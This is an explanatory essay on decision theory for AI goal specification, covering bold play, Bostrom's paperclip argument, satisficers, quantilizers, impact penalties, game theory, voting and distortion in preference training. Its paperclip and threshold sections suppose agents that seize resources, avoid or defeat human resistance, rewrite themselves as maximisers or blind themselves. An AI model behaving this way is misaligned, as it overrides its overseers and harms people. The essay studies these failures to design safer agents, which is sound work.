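Bold play works better because each unit staked loses 1/19 of a unit on average. Starting with 10 units, a timid gambler makes about 92 bets on average and loses about 4.8 units, while a bold gambler makes one bet and loses about 0.5. Both finish with either 0 or 20, so their average final sum is 20 times their probability of success, and the gambler who loses less on average succeeds more often. Moving from 10 to either 0 or 20 requires total stakes of at least 10, so no strategy can do better than a single bet of 10. Dubins and Savage proved that bold play is optimal from any starting sum when the chance of winning each bet is at most one half.

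An agent that values money linearly would not bet at all, because it keeps 10 units by not betting but ends with an average of 9.5 under bold play and 5.2 under timid play.

The comparison reverses when the odds favour the gambler. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* credits Sheldon Ross with proving that one-unit bets are then optimal. If red won with probability 20/38, a gambler with 10 units would reach 20 with probability 0.741 by timid play and 0.526 by bold play. The linear agent would stake everything on every spin. After ten spins it would have 16.7 units on average, but the chance that it had anything left would be only 0.16 per cent. So an agent that cares only about success can be more reckless or more cautious than one that values every unit equally, depending on the odds.

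Whether bold play is optimal also depends on the rules of the game. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* describes results for gamblers whose stakes are limited. If the limit is 0.3 of the target, for example, bold play is not optimal when the chance of winning is low enough. It may also not be optimal if the chance of winning varies with the gambler's fortune, or if the gambler's debt grows with each bet.

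Suppose a courier cares only about meeting a deadline. The main road always takes 30 minutes, while a short cut takes 20 minutes with probability 0.6 and 60 minutes with probability 0.4. With 40 minutes left, the courier takes the main road, which guarantees arriving on time. With 25 minutes left, the main road is certain to be too slow, so the courier takes the short cut, even though it averages 36 minutes.

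### Near misses and surpluses

A gambler who needs 20 units fails as completely with 19 as with none. With 8 units and one spin left, the gambler can't reach 20, so the success predicate gives no reason to keep the 8 units rather than throw them away. If only on-time delivery counts, a courier that has missed its deadline has no reason to deliver the parcel. What it does next depends on how its program breaks ties, as does its choice between some dominated routes and the routes that dominate them.

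Reaching the target removes the incentive to go further, which can be useful. A comment on Ryan Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) considers teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. If each extra mark earns more money, every teacher has a reason to teach to the test. If the bonus depends only on reaching a threshold, good teachers who are confident of reaching it can concentrate on real learning, provided they care about it at least a little. Weak teachers still have a reason to teach to the test, because it improves their chance of getting the bonus.

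Exact ties are less common when the agent is uncertain. If the customer's clock might be slow, a courier that is five minutes late still has some chance of success and should hurry. An agent that has almost certainly succeeded may also be able to improve its chances slightly, which can have more serious consequences.

### A fixed number of paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is a very capable AI that uses up the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that asking for a fixed number instead may not prevent this. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* summarise his argument using an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, the agent always gains more by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping.

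Suppose the task is to make a million paperclips, and the agent thinks there is a 0.001 chance that it has miscounted and made too few. A recount would catch nine in ten such errors, and the agent would then make up the shortfall, so recounting raises the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. If the recount requires a new factory full of sensors, the agent builds the factory, because cost is not part of the success predicate. Another independent recount would add 0.00009 to the probability, the one after that 0.000009, and so on.

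The argument needs several premises:

- The agent chooses whatever makes success most probable, and nothing else matters to it.
- Its probability of success never reaches 1.
- It can always do something to raise that probability.
- Using more resources does not create a greater risk of failure.
- There is no time after which its actions stop affecting success.

The assumption that only success matters to an agent holds if the agent actually maximises its probability of success, but it may not hold for a system that a designer has only trained or selected with a success predicate.

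Bostrom supports the premise about certainty by pointing out that the AI could have hallucinated making the paperclips or have false memories. A designer shouldn't rely on rounding to make the AI certain. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds a probability within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of 1 to exactly 1, which would happen after 14 of these recounts, but a program that stores the probability of failure instead can represent far smaller probabilities.

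The agent may not always have something useful to do. A recount is worthless if it repeats the mistakes of the last one, or if the agent couldn't correct an error it found. However, this gives the agent a reason to build different kinds of counter rather than stop. If the task is to make at least a million paperclips, the agent can also make spares, though these would make it fail if the task required exactly a million.

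Taking resources can be risky because people may resist. An agent with a 0.999 chance of success should not take a step that adds 0.0009 to that chance if the step has a greater than 0.0009 chance of getting its paperclips destroyed. But if the paperclips only need to have existed at some point, an agent that is switched off after making them loses at most the 0.001 it could still have gained. An agent that must make a million paperclips every year has more to lose, since resistance could stop next year's production. In both cases, resistance is less of a deterrent if the agent is capable enough to avoid or defeat it.

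A deadline limits the agent more directly. If the test is whether a million paperclips exist at midnight, nothing the agent does after midnight can affect the result, and a short deadline leaves little time to gather resources beforehand. The agent might still doubt that midnight has passed, so it could have some incentive to keep acting. "As soon as possible" is less effective than a fixed time. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that an agent told to fetch milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk. It could still gather them afterwards to check that it had made the delivery.

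Bostrom's conclusion therefore follows for a capable agent that literally maximises its probability of success at an open-ended task and can use resources without endangering that success. A weaker agent with the same specification might only waste electricity on recounts. Either agent gains very little, because once its probability of success reaches 0.999, all further recounts together add less than 0.001.

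### Stopping at an acceptable option

An agent that stops once it finds something good enough would not pursue these tiny gains. Herbert Simon proposed this kind of rule in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) as a more realistic account of human decisions. Economists had assumed that people know their options well and can calculate which is best. Simon's decision-maker instead has an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets that level. Simon later called this satisficing.

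One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who considers any price of $15,000 or more acceptable. The seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon points out that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or reject $16,000 without knowing whether anyone will offer more. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000. A seller who accepts $15,000 or more needs two offers on average and gets an average price of $17,500. Holding out for $19,000 raises the average price to $19,500 but takes ten offers on average, and a seller who holds out for $21,000 will never sell.

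Researchers have built this rule into learning programs. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses an algorithm called Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS), which stops exploring when it finds an action that exceeds the aspiration level. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), RS scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by its average reward minus the aspiration level, then picks the action with the highest score.

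Suppose RS has tried action A eight times with an average reward of 0.6 and action B twice with an average of 0.5. With an aspiration level of 0.55, A scores 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and B scores 0.2 × (−0.05) = −0.01, so RS stays with A. With a level of 0.7, both averages fall short. A scores −0.08 and B scores −0.04, so RS chooses B, which it has tried less often.

This explains why, in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, exploration does not settle when the aspiration level is too high. If a designer asks for an unattainable level of certainty, a satisficer could search endlessly, just as Bostrom's agent does. Lowering the aspiration level after repeated failures helps, but then the agent's experience partly determines what counts as good enough.

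Some researchers use satisficing mainly to save effort. Arumugam and Gummadi (2024), in *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed an agent that learns a good enough policy when the best one would take too much data to learn, and can learn optimal behaviour when that is feasible. But a policy chosen to save effort may still be harmful, because the first acceptable plan an agent finds depends on the order of its search, and a very destructive plan could come first.

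### Accepting any policy above a threshold

When a task's outcome is uncertain, a designer could tell the agent to accept any policy with at least a 0.99 probability of success. The agent can then stop once it has made a million paperclips and its probability of success is 0.999. But taking over every factory on Earth would also meet the threshold, so the rule doesn't exclude it.

Stuart Armstrong develops this objection in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer accepts any policy whose expected utility reaches a set level. An agent that maximises the same utility achieves at least as much expected utility, unless others punish it for being a maximiser. So if the satisficer could reach the level by its own efforts, rewriting itself as a maximiser is also acceptable. For an agent that can modify itself, this may also be easier than working out a complicated plan.

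The title overstates this result, because an option can be acceptable without being preferable. An agent that already meets its threshold has no need to change. A comment on the post describes one that does. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse them and expect 9, so she can reach her target only by rewriting herself.

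Sally could avoid the problem by choosing a complete policy before the toss and sticking to it. She would still have to refuse the 9 paperclips, just as a maximiser would, because only the best policy reaches her threshold. With a threshold of 8.5, she could take either prize.

It also matters whether the threshold applies to the expected number of paperclips or to the probability of making enough of them. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it passes a test that requires an expected 9 paperclips, although it will almost certainly produce none. It fails a test that requires a 0.99 probability of making at least 9. But if the designer drops the 0.99 and asks the agent to maximise the probability of making at least 9, the agent again has an incentive to keep checking.

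Requiring the agent's estimate to stay above the threshold creates another problem. Armstrong points out in the comments that once the agent was confident enough, it could blind itself or switch itself off so that no new information could lower its estimate.

A designer who uses a threshold therefore needs a rule for choosing among the policies that pass. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes one approach. The designer specifies a set of acceptable expected totals for several quantities, and the agent uses separate performance and safety criteria to choose among the policies whose expected totals fall within that set. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* introduces the simplest case, where the agent makes the expected value of one quantity equal a target.

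Suppose the courier's quantity is 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 otherwise, and the target is 0.8. The slow route meets the target exactly, and so does a coin toss between the fast route, which delivers with probability 0.7, and the steady route, which delivers with probability 0.9. If the safety criterion is to avoid losing parcels, the courier takes the slow route, because the coin toss loses the parcel with probability 0.15.

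But this courier gives up the steady route, which delivers more parcels and never loses one. An aspiration range from 0.8 to 1 would allow that route, but would also allow the agent to seek near-certainty again. An upper limit on an expected total also allows extreme results, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of making 10,000 paperclips meets an expected target of ten. The safety criteria have to exclude such policies, so most of the protection depends on how well the designer writes those criteria.

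### Adding costs to the objective

The designer could instead subtract a penalty for resource use from the value of success. If success is worth 1 and each recount carries a penalty of 0.00002, the agent makes the recounts that raise the probability of success by 0.0009 and 0.00009, but not the one that raises it by 0.000009. Once the probability reaches 0.999, the agent will never accept more than 0.001 in further penalties, because the probability can rise by only another 0.001. Even a small penalty can therefore stop the behaviour that Bostrom describes. Discounting delayed success penalises the use of time in a similar way.

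Penalizing resource use makes the specification cardinal, since the designer must decide how much of each resource a success is worth. The agent still has no reason to conserve anything the designer hasn't penalized. If the designer penalizes the use of electricity and steel but forgets water, the agent has a reason to choose the method that uses the most water whenever that method saves a little steel.

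A general penalty for side effects could cover harms that the designer didn't list. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks such a penalty above the task. The penalty, called attainable utility preservation, applies to actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals. The task's utility has a limit, so if the higher priorities have large enough weights, no gain on the task can justify a larger penalty. The proof replaces any message that has more than the minimum impact with a truthful message that has the minimum, before taking the task into account.

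With this order, a gain in certainty of 0.0009, or even 0.9, could not justify a new factory if a lower-impact option were available. For an agent that sends messages, a harmless message may also be useful. But a courier has to use roads and move parcels to be useful, and it will stay at the depot if that has the least impact. The designer can allow some impact, but has to choose how much and trust that the measure captures the harms that matter.

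### Quantilizers

In *Quantilizers* (2015), Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit the agent without listing what it should avoid. The designer supplies a base distribution γ over actions, such as the probability that a person doing the same job would take each one. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked ones whose probabilities under γ add up to q, and picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what a person might do.

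This selection multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/q. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, and c(a) is any cost that is never negative, then

expected cost = sum of Q(a)c(a) ≤ sum of [γ(a)/q]c(a) = (1/q) × the expected cost under γ.

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the resulting limits. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. These limits hold even if the designer does not know what the cost is. If one person in a million would seize a factory to make the paperclips, a 0.01-quantilizer does so with probability at most 1 in 10,000, whereas a maximiser does so whenever it is the best way to succeed.

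No method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. If a method took some action with more than 1/q times its base probability, the guarantee would fail if that action were the only harmful one. The best a method can do within this limit is to raise the probability of the highest-ranked actions to 1/q times their base probability until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

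The guarantee also answers Armstrong's objection. Building a maximiser may be an excellent way to succeed, but if it is rare under the base distribution, it remains fairly rare under the quantilizer. By contrast, as Carey notes, an agent that maximises utility minus a penalty for unusual actions tends to settle on a single action. If that action causes hidden harm, there is no general limit on the harm.

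The designer has to balance performance against hidden harm when choosing q. Suppose the plans in the base distribution have success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and their expected hidden harm is equivalent to losing 0.005 of a success. The best fraction q of plans then has an average success probability of 1 − q/2 and an expected hidden harm of at most 0.005/q.

| q | Average probability of success | Greatest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net value |
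|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

Here q = 0.1 gives the best guarantee. Carey shows that this advantage depends on the hidden effects being harmful and potentially unlimited. If the harm has a known limit, maximising may be better. If an action's hidden effects could be either enormously good or enormously bad, only imitation still provides a guarantee, because a quantilizer may leave out the actions whose hidden benefits made the base distribution acceptable on average. MIRI likewise warns that quantilizers perform poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

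A quantilizer's safety also depends on how ambitious the task is. If only one person in a billion would find a successful plan, q must be about a billionth for the agent to succeed reliably, and the guarantee then only limits expected cost to a billion times that of the base distribution. Carey similarly treats a language model that imitates human text as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would have written the prompt. This probability is usually tiny, so the guarantee is weak.

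Repeated decisions also weaken it. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately on each of six days can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution, even though each day's action becomes at most ten times as likely. This matters if the harm comes from the combination of actions, such as a series of small purchases that together corner a market. Applying a single 0.1-quantilizer to complete six-day plans keeps the factor to at most ten, but the designer then needs a base distribution over whole plans, including how a person would respond to events during the six days.

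## Games between agents and choices for groups

So far, the probabilities on the courier's routes have come from traffic and depots, which do not respond to the courier's plans. Another agent may respond, so each agent's best action can depend on what the other does. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Some equilibria depend only on how the players rank the outcomes, while others also depend on how strongly they prefer one outcome to another.

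### The game of chicken

Two couriers drive towards each other on a one-lane road. Each can dare (drive on) or swerve. Each courier ranks the outcomes from best to worst: winning (it dares and the other swerves), both swerving, losing (it swerves and the other dares) and crashing (both dare). Each does best to dare if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other dares. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither courier randomises, and in each of them one courier dares and the other swerves. Any strictly increasing rescaling of the utilities leaves these equilibria unchanged, because they depend only on how each courier ranks the outcomes.

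In a mixed equilibrium, players choose at random with fixed probabilities. A courier will randomise only if daring and swerving are equally good, which depends on the probability p that the other courier dares. With utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four outcomes, daring has an expected utility of 4(1 − p) + p and swerving has 3(1 − p) + 2p, which are equal when p = 0.5. If the utility of a crash is −7 instead of 1, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but daring now has an expected utility of 4(1 − p) − 7p and the two are equal when p = 0.1. Since a crash happens only when both couriers dare, its probability falls from 0.25 to 0.01.

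In general, p = g/(g + h), where g is the gain from winning instead of both swerving, and h is the loss from crashing instead of losing. The ranking implies only that g and h are positive, so p could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each courier's probability of daring has to make the other courier indifferent between daring and swerving, so it oddly depends on the other courier's utilities rather than its own. If a designer lowers the value of a crash to −7 for one courier only, that courier still dares with probability 0.5 in the mixed equilibrium, while its opponent dares with probability 0.1.

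The couriers could also coordinate through a mediator that privately recommends an action to each. If neither can gain by ignoring its recommendation, the result is a correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974. Suppose the mediator recommends swerving to both couriers with probability s, and otherwise picks one at random to dare. A courier advised to swerve might win by daring, but it might also crash. Following the advice is worthwhile if sg ≤ ½(1 − s)h. The largest possible s is 1/3 with the first set of utilities and 9/11 with a crash at −7. A public coin toss to decide who dares works with any utilities that fit the ranking, because it only selects one of the two pure equilibria.

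### How far the numbers can change

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) includes a von Neumann-Morgenstern ranking of lotteries for each player in its definition of a game with cardinal payoffs. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) considers transformations that convert each player's utility in each outcome separately. The only ones that preserve the Nash equilibria of every game multiply all of a player's utilities by one positive number and add a constant that can differ for each combination of the other players' actions.

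For example, we can add 10 to a courier's utility whenever the other courier dares. Losing is then worth 12 and crashing 11, so both are better than winning, which is worth 4, but the equilibria don't change. A courier can't choose the other's action, so its strategy depends only on how its own two actions compare for each action the other might take. If every player in a game has an action that is strictly best whatever the others do, any increasing rescaling of the utilities also preserves the only equilibrium.

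Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026), in *Nash without Numbers*, report a conjecture by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer that no one can define mixed equilibria for rankings without cardinal utilities. They propose a substitute based on voting, in which a player ranks its own actions for each action the opponent might take. Each ranking counts as a vote, weighted by the probability of the opponent's action, and a voting rule selects the best response.

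In chicken, a majority vote favours daring when the opponent dares with probability below 0.5, and swerving when the probability is higher. In the mixed equilibrium, each player therefore always dares with probability 0.5, even if a crash would destroy both vans. The designer no longer has to supply utilities, but the voting rule has the same effect as setting g equal to h. Gemp and colleagues point out that the usual Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the votes are scores equal to the player's utilities.

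### Chicken with pass-or-fail goals

An action is weakly dominant if it is at least as good as every alternative whatever the opponent does, and better than each alternative in at least one case. In chicken, neither action is weakly dominant when the couriers rank all four outcomes separately. With binary goals, the cutoff between success and failure can fall in three places in that ranking.

| What counts as success | If the other swerves | If the other dares | Weakly dominant action |
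|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | Only daring succeeds | Both actions fail | Dare |
| Winning or both swerving | Both actions succeed | Both actions fail | None |
| Anything except a crash | Both actions succeed | Only swerving succeeds | Swerve |

Two couriers that care only about winning will crash if each takes its weakly dominant action. The crash is an equilibrium because a courier that swerved alone would still not win. Two couriers that care only about avoiding a crash both swerve. If a courier of one type meets a courier of the other, the one that wants to win does. With the middle test, each courier's success depends entirely on the other's action, so its goal gives it no reason to prefer either action.

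### Boolean games

A designer can write such goals as logical formulas. If d₁ means that the first courier dares and d₂ that the second does, the first courier's goal of winning is d₁ ∧ ¬d₂ ("d₁ and not d₂"), and the goal of avoiding a crash is ¬(d₁ ∧ d₂). Paul Harrenstein and colleagues introduced Boolean games of this kind in 2001, for two players with opposite goals. *Boolean games revisited*, by Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and colleagues, extended them to any number of players and any goals. Each player controls some true-or-false variables and succeeds if its formula is true. With 20 players who control one variable each, a table of utilities would need more than a million entries per player, while one short formula per player may be enough.

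An outcome is a pure equilibrium if every player either has achieved its goal or cannot achieve it alone. In an example from Bonzon and colleagues, two players share the goal a ∧ ¬b, where the first controls a and the second controls b. For instance, a could mean that a courier sets off and b that a depot keeps its gate shut. Setting off with the gate open is an equilibrium. Staying at home with the gate shut is also an equilibrium, because neither player can achieve the goal alone. Setting off and opening the gate are weakly dominant, so players that avoid weakly dominated actions reach the better equilibrium.

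Finding an equilibrium can be hard. According to *Towards Tractable Boolean Games* (Dunne and Wooldridge, 2012), checking whether a given outcome is a pure equilibrium is co-NP-complete, because one has to rule out every other combination of values that a dissatisfied player could choose. Deciding whether any pure equilibrium exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because it adds a search over outcomes to that check. Bonzon and colleagues show that this second problem becomes NP-complete if each goal is a list of alternatives, each of which requires some variables to be true and others to be false.

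Dunne and Wooldridge shorten the check by considering only deviations that change at most k variables. An outcome can therefore pass even though a player could achieve its goal by changing more than k variables.

Mixed equilibria of Boolean games do not need measured utilities, since a player with a binary goal maximises its probability of success. But they are still hard to analyse. *EGuaranteeNash for Boolean Games is NEXP-Hard* (2013) shows that it is NEXP-hard to decide whether some equilibrium gives every player at least a specified chance of success, so no program can solve every case in polynomial time.

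In *Simulating cardinal preferences in Boolean games*, Ianovski and Ong (2017) prove further results of this kind by making binary goals behave like graded ones. In matching pennies, one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Both players randomise evenly in equilibrium, so each succeeds with probability 1/2. For any fraction v between 0 and 1, Ianovski and Ong construct a game in which the first player succeeds with probability exactly v. When this game is part of a larger one, the player acts as if reaching the smaller game were worth v, much as an uncertain target turns success into a graded utility. They recommend this only as a proof technique, because it would be an awkward way to model real preferences.

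### Combining several people's rankings

A courier may also have to serve several people who disagree. Suppose three neighbours share a delivery and rank the possible times.

- Ana: morning ≻ afternoon ≻ evening
- Ben: afternoon ≻ evening ≻ morning
- Cat: evening ≻ morning ≻ afternoon

Two of the three neighbours prefer morning to afternoon, two prefer afternoon to evening, and two prefer evening to morning. A courier that followed the majority on each pair would have cyclic preferences, although each neighbour's ranking is transitive.

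In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules can't solve the problem either. If there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting these conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
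- No one is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

The Borda rule fails the condition about pairs. It gives an option one point for each option that a person ranks below it, then adds up the points. If three people rank morning ≻ afternoon ≻ evening and two rank afternoon ≻ evening ≻ morning, afternoon beats morning by 7 points to 6. If those two people instead rank afternoon ≻ morning ≻ evening, morning wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed which of morning and afternoon they prefer.

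This also gives people a reason to lie. If the second ranking is the honest one, the two people who prefer the afternoon can get it by pretending to like the evening more than the morning. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that every rule for picking a single winner from rankings has this weakness, unless one person, called a dictator, always decides the winner or at most two options can ever win.

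### Approval voting

The conflict disappears if preferences are dichotomous, meaning that each person finds every time either acceptable or unacceptable. Under approval voting, people name all the options they accept, and the option with the most approvals wins. Ranking options by their number of approvals always gives a complete and transitive order, and it meets Arrow's conditions. The difference between the approvals for A and B is the number of people who accept only A minus the number who accept only B, so it depends only on how people compare those two options.

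Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn showed in 1978 that approval voting is also strategy-proof for such voters, meaning that nobody can gain by lying. An honest ballot gives the highest possible count to every option the voter accepts and the lowest to every option they reject, so no other ballot can raise the probability of an acceptable winner, even if the rule breaks ties at random.

This argument assumes that people have only two levels of preference. If Ana loves mornings, tolerates afternoons and hates evenings, whether she should approve the afternoon depends on which time she expects to be the main rival to the morning. So a designer who asks for approvals may still get strategic answers.

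Approval voting can also ignore minorities. If three of five neighbours accept parcels only in the morning and the other two only in the evening, every delivery comes in the morning. In *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences* (2005), Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong found that choosing at random among the most approved outcomes is efficient and strategy-proof, and treats people and outcomes equally. But in general, no rule with these properties can also give each of n people at least a 1/n chance of an outcome they accept.

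### Adding up utilities

With cardinal utilities, the courier can also take account of how strongly people feel. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences, and also the group's, satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. He added only that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

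W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c.

The proof uses the fact that an even mixture of two lotteries has an expected utility halfway between theirs, for each person and for the group. By Harsanyi's condition, the group's expected utility depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. A function of those utilities that preserves mixtures must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

The theorem does not determine the weights, so the designer has to decide how to compare people's utilities. Ana's preferences are the same whether her utilities run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 10, but the second scale gives her ten times the influence unless the designer divides her weight by ten. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 is simple, but it gives a person waiting for medicine the same range as a person waiting for socks. Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds with cardinal utilities if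 the rule cannot compare one person's utilities with another's.

Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. If two customers have equal claims to the last delivery slot, the equally weighted sum of their expected utilities is the same whether one of them gets it outright or a coin toss decides. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. A designer who agrees has to include the fairness of the procedure in the outcomes or give up the independence axiom for the group.

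### Distortion

Even if utilities are comparable, people may report only rankings. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to measure how much this can cost. A voting rule's distortion is the largest possible value of

total utility of the best option ÷ total utility of the option the rule chooses,

over all the utilities that people with those rankings might have.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose 50 people prefer a morning delivery and 50 prefer an evening one, and the rule picks the morning. The first group may hardly care and value both times at about 0.5, while the second group values the evening at 1 and the morning at 0. The total utility is then about 25 for the morning and 75 for the evening, so the rule's choice gives about a third of the utility the evening would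 have given. Picking the evening would have carried the same risk.

With more options, the loss can be much larger, even if each person's utilities add up to 1. Suppose three people have different favourites among four options but all rank B second: A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, C ≻ B ≻ D ≻ A and D ≻ B ≻ A ≻ C. The Borda rule picks B, with 6 points against 4 for each of the others. If each person values their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, B is worth nothing to anyone, so the Borda rule's distortion is infinite. But if each person values their top two options at 0.5 each, B is worth three times as much in total as any other option.

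Plurality voting, which picks the option most often ranked first, does better in the worst case. With m options, at least 1/m of the voters rank the winner first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m². No option's average can exceed 1, so the distortion is at most m². Anshelevich and colleagues report that no rule without randomness can improve on the order of m², while the best randomised rules have a distortion of roughly √m.

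Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, draw people's values at random and find that every voting rule has high distortion on average, not only in carefully chosen examples. If the values are binary, however, asking each person one question about a value, in addition to their ranking, is enough for nearly optimal results. Approval ballots would show where each person's acceptable options end, which a ranking doesn't.

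### Distortion in training from human preferences

Companies often train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility such training can lose when users disagree. They assume utilities between 0 and 1 and the Bradley-Terry model, in which a user is more likely to choose the response they prefer when the difference in utility is larger. The parameter β controls how reliable these choices are. With β = 5, a user picks the better response 99.3 per cent of the time if the utilities differ by 1, and 62.2 per cent of the time if they differ by 0.1. A utility difference ten times as large therefore moves the probability only about four times as far from one half.

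Comparison data can therefore fail to reveal a minority's strong preferences. Suppose 19.9 per cent of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With β = 5, each response wins half of its comparisons with any other. A has an average utility of 0.199 and the others have 0.080, but if each user makes only one comparison, no method can tell which response is A. When there are many responses, any method will usually choose one other than A, with an average utility about 2.5 times lower.

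Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is 2.53 for β = 5 and close to β/2 for large β. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a policy, possibly a random one, that no permitted alternative beats in more than half of comparisons on average.

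The more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits one set of numerical rewards to all users' comparisons and trains the model to maximise them. Without other constraints, it produces the same response as the Borda rule, and its distortion is at least about β when β is large. Developers usually constrain the trained model to stay close to the original, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

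In a numerical version of the proof, β = 5 and 97.5 per cent of users value responses A, B and C at 0.2, 0 and 1, while the remaining 2.5 per cent value B at 1 and the others at 0. A has an average utility of 0.195 and B has 0.025. But because of the few users who value B, it beats C in 3.1 per cent of comparisons, while A beats C in only 3.0 per cent. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, RLHF gives B a higher reward than A. If the original model almost never produces C and the trained model has to stay close to it, RLHF then favours B, and users get about an eighth of the utility they would get from A.

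Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested several methods on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained each method on one simulated comparison per person and measured the results on separate ratings. For the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. Their own method, which can give different groups different responses, reduced it to 1.08. They also prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 or less with enough data if almost all its members share a favourite response that the model is free to give. The method then only has to identify the favourite, without measuring how much anyone prefers it.

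## Tasks that take many steps

The courier has so far chosen a route and waited for the result. On a real round it decides again at every junction, and each decision affects the later ones. AI researchers usually model such tasks as Markov decision processes. These consist of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a starting state, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The reward function R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s. If a run's rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, its return is

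r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on what came before.

A reward function is a cardinal specification because it gives every run a utility, but that utility must be a sum of one number per step. This restriction makes planning much easier. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the expected value of the next state, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. Dynamic programming uses this rule to find the best action in each state without listing the possible runs.

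Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number never changes the task, but adding a constant to each of them can. Suppose a courier receives a reward of 10 for a delivery and −1 for each step, with no discounting. A three-step route scores 7 and an eight-step route scores 2. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for every step, the scores become 13 and 18, so the courier takes the longer route.

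A designer can always safely add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, where Φ is a number, called a potential, that the designer gives each state. Over a whole run the potentials cancel, except for that of the starting state, provided any final state has a potential of 0. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) illustrates the danger of other additions with a marathon runner who rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. Unless she also penalises slower days, her best plan is to repeatedly slow down and then improve.

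### Tasks that no reward function expresses

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, test a version of it by asking whether a designer who already knows what she wants can always convey it with a Markov reward function. They consider three kinds of task:

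- A set of acceptable policies, which is a binary specification that applies to policies instead of runs. A reward function expresses it if the acceptable policies all have the highest expected return and every other policy has a lower one.
- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of runs of a fixed length, which may also be incomplete.

The last two kinds of task are ordinal. For each of the three kinds, Abel and colleagues prove that there is an environment and a task of that kind that no Markov reward function expresses. Abel and Ho informally restate this as the claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward function expresses. That claim is too strong, because in an environment with one state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest always expresses the set.

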